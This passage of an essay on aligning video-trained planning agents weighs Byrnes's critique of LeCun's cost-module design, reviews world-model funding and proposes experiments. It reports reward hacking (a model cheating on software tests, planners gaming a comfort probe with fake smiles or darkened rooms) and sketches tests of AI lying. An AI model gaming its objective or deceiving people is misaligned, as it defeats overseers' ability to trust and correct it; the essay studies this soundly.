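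The critic can make errors of its own. It learns from situations the agent has already been in, so its predictions are least reliable for plans unlike anything the agent has tried. If it badly overrates one strange plan, the planner will tend to pick that plan.

Developers could label such failures as bad and retrain the network, if they noticed them in time and could undo the damage. LeCun's design makes this harder because its cost function is fixed. This prevents drift but also keeps training from correcting the function's mistakes, so engineers would have to replace it between versions.

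One reader argued that Byrnes had misread the design, since the intrinsic cost receives the world model's codes, not raw video. Strange textures might then fool it less easily. Byrnes accepted that this could reduce the problem but thought it would make labelling harder. The codes for a patient who is physically comfortable but distressed might emphasise either fact, depending on what the agent was attending to. The codes also change as the world model learns, while the intrinsic cost stays the same.

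*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a longer reply to the essay, suggests changes to LeCun's architecture. In the comments, its writer also proposed training separate networks to translate the world model's states into text that people can check. The writer would also keep the upper levels of the world model nearly unchanged for perhaps five years at a time. These measures might keep the labels accurate, but the agent would learn much more slowly, and the translator networks would reintroduce language.

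Another possible fix is to penalise plans that are unlike anything in the training data. Byrnes sees some promise in this, but he expects the obvious versions to stop an AI from learning new things or doing research. That would be a serious limitation for an AI scientist or the very capable AI that LeCun ultimately wants to build. It would matter little for a household robot like the one that looks after Ruth, which chooses among a few hundred familiar plans and doesn't need to invent anything.

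### What exists in 2026

LeCun doesn't appear to have answered Byrnes's objection in detail. According to *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, he claimed in a talk at MIT that his design would make AI safe and steerable. In a newer lecture, reported by Brown University (2026), he said that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the outcomes of their actions, and that acting without such predictions might be dangerous. He is right that a robot has to foresee a cut to avoid it, but foreseeing the cut changes what a planner does only if its cost function or guardrails take the cut into account.

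No public system seems to include the social part of the design. V-JEPA 2-AC has a world model and a planner, but the planner only minimizes the distance to the goal picture. Its only feature resembling a guardrail is a cap on how far the arm can move at each step, and it has no critic.

LeCun's comparison with aeroplanes fits the physical guardrails well, because engineers know what a collision is and can measure how close a robot came to one. No one can yet write down what the social terms should measure, so the comparison fits them poorly. Byrnes compares the project to engineering a new intelligent species and giving only a few sentences to whether it will care about people. He thinks the problem can probably be solved, since human brains sometimes produce kind people. But he allows that the right code may not be enough, and that a kind mind might have to grow up in a human body, among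 other people, at human speed.

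## Whether alignment research should prepare now

Researchers who work on motives for text-light agents have less time for language models, which are already widely used and have their own problems. Whether the work is worth doing now depends on how likely powerful text-light agents are, how much warning people would get before someone built one, and whether today's research would still apply to it.

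### The money behind world models

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs in Paris to build world models. The company has raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). Dina describes a sum of about that size as its seed round, a start-up's first large investment. Fei-Fei Li's World Labs is the other well-funded newcomer. Techstrong's *From Words to Worlds* (2026) reports that the two companies together raised $2.64 billion between February and August 2026.

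Other companies have joined them. The Deep View lists funding rounds of $900 million for Luma, $320 million for General Intuition and $315 million for Runway. In *ChatGPT and Claude?* (2026), Olson notes that Nvidia, Alibaba and Tencent all released world models within two weeks in April.

Much of this money funds products other than agents trained on little text. World Labs' first product, Marble, builds three-dimensional scenes from text and images, according to Metavert's *World Labs vs Ami Labs*. Fortune (2026) describes one start-up that makes video-game worlds and another that predicts the weather. A simulator with no policy or planner has no dispositions to worry about, although someone could later build an agent around it.

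AMI's work is closer to the kind of system at issue here, since LeCun wants world models for agents that plan. Tech Brew (2025) reports that he forecast in 2025 that world models would be the dominant design within three to five years (2028 to 2030), and that nobody sensible would then use today's kind of language model. But Sacra reports that in March 2026 AMI was still doing basic research and planned to train on more video before testing anything with industrial partners.

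ABC News reports that investors are committing trillions of dollars to developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. AMI's and World Labs' $2.64 billion is less than 0.3% of $1 trillion.

### Byrnes's two-way argument

Byrnes thinks the money matters little, because he expects the decisive advance to be an idea that is cheap to run. His reason for expecting it concerns *superintelligence*, an AI that is much better than people at almost everything. Such a system would have to go far beyond what people already know, and in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* he argues that copying people can't take it there. That leaves two possibilities:

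- Language models keep getting most of their ability from copying people. They then never reach superintelligence, and someone eventually reaches it with a different design that searches for actions that achieve its objectives.
- Someone finds a way to take language models far beyond human knowledge. Byrnes thinks this would require the same kind of search.

In both cases, the kindness of the people in the training text no longer explains what the system does. Byrnes expects the first case but says his conclusion hardly depends on which one occurs.

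He supports the argument with a thought experiment in which millions of language models spend thousands of years in a virtual world inside a sealed box, with no new data from people. Humanity was once in a similar position and invented science, technology and a $100 trillion economy. To do the same, the models would have to keep learning, so some process would have to select which new ideas to add to their weights. Errors would pile up if the models kept whatever seemed right. They could keep making progress by keeping whatever worked, but each century would further dilute what they had learned from human text.

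One reader objected that people invent things without being ruthless, so a system that copied how people learn might do the same. Byrnes replied that language models can imitate a person before and after a month of studying an abstract branch of mathematics, but can't imitate how the person changes over that month, at least not well enough to work for an unfamiliar subject. This claim about existing models doesn't show that training on long records of people learning would fail, so the argument is more useful as a warning about AI systems' motives than as a forecast of which design will prevail.

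Research on how to give decent motives to an AI that plans by search would be useful even if LeCun's company fails and agents keep learning mainly from text. If such an AI read every book in the world, it would learn human concepts and norms but not the disposition to act on them. Only research on problems caused by a lack of text depends on someone building agents that learn mainly from video.

### What language models did in 2026

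Language models have gone further beyond human knowledge than one would expect from Byrnes's argument. Kakaes reports in *Transformation* that 10,000 of OpenAI's agents resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is 17 million lines of computer code, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

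In *Foom & Doom 1*, the companion to *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes had used the same problem, the Riemann hypothesis, to answer critics who say that if a much better learning algorithm existed, someone would have found it. He replied that the hypothesis had also resisted everyone for a long time, and its proof might still turn out to be simple. The proof counts against his view that language models will remain minor research tools, but it doesn't refute his point about algorithms.

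He had already changed his view a little by early 2026, when he told Liron, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, that he supposed he was surprised by how much language models could do. He had also stopped predicting that they would plateau, and now says only that they will stay weak at building new concepts on top of other new concepts.

Byrnes could reply that mathematics suits search unusually well, because a program can check every step. The proofs might then be early examples of his second possibility, in which language models get their power from search. If so, the main question is whether such models keep their text prior, and the o3 snapshots and Leike's audits give mixed evidence on that.

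Builders of physical AI keep adding language because it helps, as with Cosmos 3, SWAM and Google DeepMind's robot models. Even AMI may end up with a mixed system. Sacra describes a partnership with the company Nabla in which AMI's world models would underlie clinical AI agents, which would need to read patients' notes to be of much use.

LeCun and Randall Balestriero report in an October 2026 study that a small model forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size, according to Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*. But a better training method could be used on text as well as video. Tech Times reports that preprints from LeCun's circle in May showed that current models of the kind he favors are brittle.

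A powerful agent that has learned almost no language therefore looks unlikely in the next few years, and much less likely than a powerful planner that has learned plenty.

### What the companies disclose

Outsiders can judge how little a system relies on text only if its developer describes the training data. Meta's papers on V-JEPA and NVIDIA's report on Cosmos 3 do this in detail, but start-ups have less reason to do so. Joel Jang, who had worked on NVIDIA's model for humanoid robots, left to found Dream Labs. He had not publicly revealed the company's plans when Palazzolo and Hornstein reported on it in *Startup Founded by Ex-Nvidia Researcher Among New World Models Endeavors*.

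Safety claims, such as LeCun's about his own design, are easier to find than evidence for them. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes writes that almost everyone he can think of who is seeking a more powerful successor to language models describes the work in words that suggest safety, such as "controllability" and "robustness". He thinks these people are sincere but mistaken, and he worries that campaigners who oppose language models will see them as allies.

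AMI also plans to offer a version that customers can download and adapt, according to Sacra. A customer could then change the cost function or remove a guardrail without AMI's knowledge. For any such product, the most useful facts to publish would be how much text it was trained on (including captions used to train its encoder), what its planner minimises, and how it behaves around people when its task gives it no reason to be careful.

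### How much warning there would be

Byrnes guesses that a new design would need only 0 to 30 person-years of work to get from its first impressive results to superintelligence. A team of 15 could do 30 person-years of work in two years, which is also the longest he expects it to take. He thinks a single training run might be enough. The forecast AI 2027 assumes that the same progress with language models would take millions of person-years.

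He reasons that language models became useful early because copying people easily gave them human knowledge. A design that doesn't copy people has to work out language and ideas for itself, as AlphaZero worked out chess and Go without human games, so it would look unimpressive until most of the hard work was done. AlphaZero's developers needed a lot of effort to get it to the level of a skilled player and very little more to get it far past that level.

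The case for preparing now depends on there being a fairly simple, undiscovered algorithm behind human intelligence. The brain is some evidence for one, since the instructions for building it fit into a small genome. But starting a company or caring for a patient lacks the single clear objective and perfect simulator that Go has, so a machine might have to learn such things in real time.

The systems closest to the design LeCun published in 2022 have so far improved slowly and in public. Meta's planner could move a cup by 2025, and a better encoder made it somewhat more reliable in 2026. If progress continues this way, researchers will have years of warning.

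That could change if language models stopped improving. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten pointed out that the big laboratories are content to scale up their current designs, but could all start looking for a new one at once if scaling began to fail. They would have far more people and computers than AMI does.

### Which methods need a model that can read

Some of today's alignment methods work through the meaning of sentences, and others need only a network and its behaviour.

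| Method | What it requires | With a text-light agent |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules in the prompt | The model understands the rules | Fails |
| Training on documents about well-behaved AIs | The model learns from reading | Fails |
| Inoculation prompting | An instruction changes what an example means | Fails |
| Reading the model's reasoning | The model reasons in words | Fails, though engineers could inspect a planner's predictions |
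| Automated auditing | The model can hold a conversation | Needs rebuilding with staged scenes |
| Human ratings | People can judge what the model does | Works, with clips in place of written answers |
| Probes and sparse autoencoders | Access to the network's codes | Works, but features are harder to name |
| Penalties for departing from human behaviour | Records of human actions | Works |
| A separate model that supervises | The supervisor understands what it sees | Works as well as the supervisor judges video |
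| Limits on speed, force and access, and an off switch | Control of the hardware | Works |

The methods that fail are mostly the ones that need little human labor. A developer can write a rule in a minute and have a language model produce thousands of documents overnight. Most of the methods that still work need people to watch clips, record demonstrations or stage scenes.

The mathematics of interpretability would still apply to video models, but the methods would be somewhat less useful. Wang and colleagues could identify the "toxic persona" feature by reading the text that activated it. A feature in a video model might respond to a hand moving quickly toward a face. The clips that activate it might show slaps, shaving and children having their faces painted, and researchers would need many more examples to tell whether the feature is related to harm.

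Unlike a language model, a planner such as V-JEPA 2-AC scores its predictions against an objective that engineers can read. Engineers could also train a decoder to turn the best-scoring prediction into a picture, and look at it before the robot's arm moved. The picture would reveal a plan to shove someone's hand aside, but it wouldn't show that a snack the robot planned to take belonged to someone else.

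### Is early work wasted?

An obvious objection to preparing now is that nobody can align a machine whose design is unknown. Researchers have been wrong about the design before, when they expected the game-playing agents that Leike recalled.

Some of what people learned about objectives from those agents still applies, however. Byrnes points out that researchers who built them know from experience that the agents exploit any flaw in their objective, and he cites a 2020 DeepMind post. The same problem returned when language models began to learn from automatic checks. For example, Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on software tests.

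The designs are already partly known. LeCun has published his, and Byrnes notes that anyone who expects brain-like AI can study brains now. He thinks alignment research has to happen while such AI still seems irrelevant, because there won't be time for it later.

A better reason to wait is that AI may soon do this research itself. If language models can prove the Riemann hypothesis, a week of their work in 2029 might achieve more than a researcher's whole career does today. Byrnes expects them to help no more than other research software does, which is hard to defend after November. But the mathematicians could check the proof with software, and no program can check whether a robot cares about Ruth or only about her smile. To check such work, people would need staged scenes, labelled clips and human ratings. These take time to build, and future AIs doing this research would need them too.

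Few people seem to be doing any of this. Byrnes guesses that more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance expect language models to lead smoothly to superintelligence. Liron says that probably only a handful of people are directly attempting the whole problem. Both estimates are impressions from people who already think the area is neglected, and both leave out robotics researchers who test for physical safety.

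A rough calculation suggests how many would be enough. Suppose each doubling of the number of researchers on a problem adds the same amount of progress. The best way to divide researchers between problems is then in proportion to

chance the design matters × chance that waiting would be too late × chance the work still applies

With invented numbers, text-light agents might score 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.015, and language models 0.9 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.72. Out of 1,000 researchers, about 20 should then work on text-light agents. If the chance that such agents matter is 1% instead of 10%, that number falls to about two. A sceptic could therefore reasonably think a handful of people is already enough, while someone who gives LeCun a one-in-ten chance of being right should want several times as many. Research on planners' motives in general deserves more people, since it would also apply to planners trained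 on a lot of text.

### Three experiments possible today

Researchers could replace some of these guesses with measurements, using small models and simulated people.

Tong and colleagues have already trained networks from scratch on chosen mixtures of text and video. Researchers could train one network on video and robot data and another on the same data plus ordinary web text, keeping captioned images out of the training of both. They would adapt both networks to control a delivery robot and bring them to the same level of skill, because clumsiness can look like rudeness. Both would then receive the same reward of one point per parcel.

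The test would consist of encounters in which being courteous slows the robot down and goes unrewarded. For example, someone on crutches might follow the robot to a door, or a child might be playing in the corridor. Researchers would need about 400 encounters with each robot to tell one that is considerate 60% of the time from one that is considerate 50% of the time. They would also need several training runs of each kind, because two runs can differ by chance.

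If the robot with text was more considerate, and stayed so as it collected more reward, that would be evidence against the view that text doesn't matter for robots. If the two behaved alike, adding text would look like a poor way to make video-trained robots considerate. Researchers could also use each network as the world model for a planner, keeping the reward the same. On Byrnes's account, text would then make little difference, except that the planner would better predict who will complain.

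Developers might be able to label feelings in a video model and reward a robot for good ones, but only if the labels stay accurate when the robot searches hard for high scores. To test this, researchers could train a probe for comfort on V-JEPA 2.1's representations and give its score to a planner in a simulated care home. The simulator would keep a record of how each resident was doing that the planner couldn't see. The home would also contain possible ways to raise the score without helping residents, such as a screen that can show smiling faces and a switch that turns off the lights.

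The planner would choose among 10 plans, then 100, 1,000 and 10,000. Byrnes's argument suggests that the residents' real comfort would rise at first and then fall. If comfort kept rising up to 10,000 plans in many different homes, LeCun's cost module would look much more practical. A second probe, on a model trained with captions, would show whether text helps. If only the video model's probe failed, developers would have good reason to keep a text-trained judge in the system.

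Byrnes argues that a language model that keeps learning without people will either stall or become ruthless. Researchers could test this on a small scale by putting copies of an open model in a sealed, invented world whose materials, laws of nature and markets don't appear in any text. Training would reinforce whatever earned the copies more, without any new human data.

After each round, the researchers would measure how well the copies coped with parts of the world they hadn't seen, and how often they lied to a trading partner when lying would benefit them and nobody could find out. Steady gains in skill with no loss of honesty would be serious evidence against Byrnes's view. If honesty fell with every doubling of skill, people who work only on language models would have to expect the text prior's influence to run out, and they too would need to look for motives that don't depend on it.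 If skill stopped improving, the result would be less conclusive, because a better learning method might have kept going.
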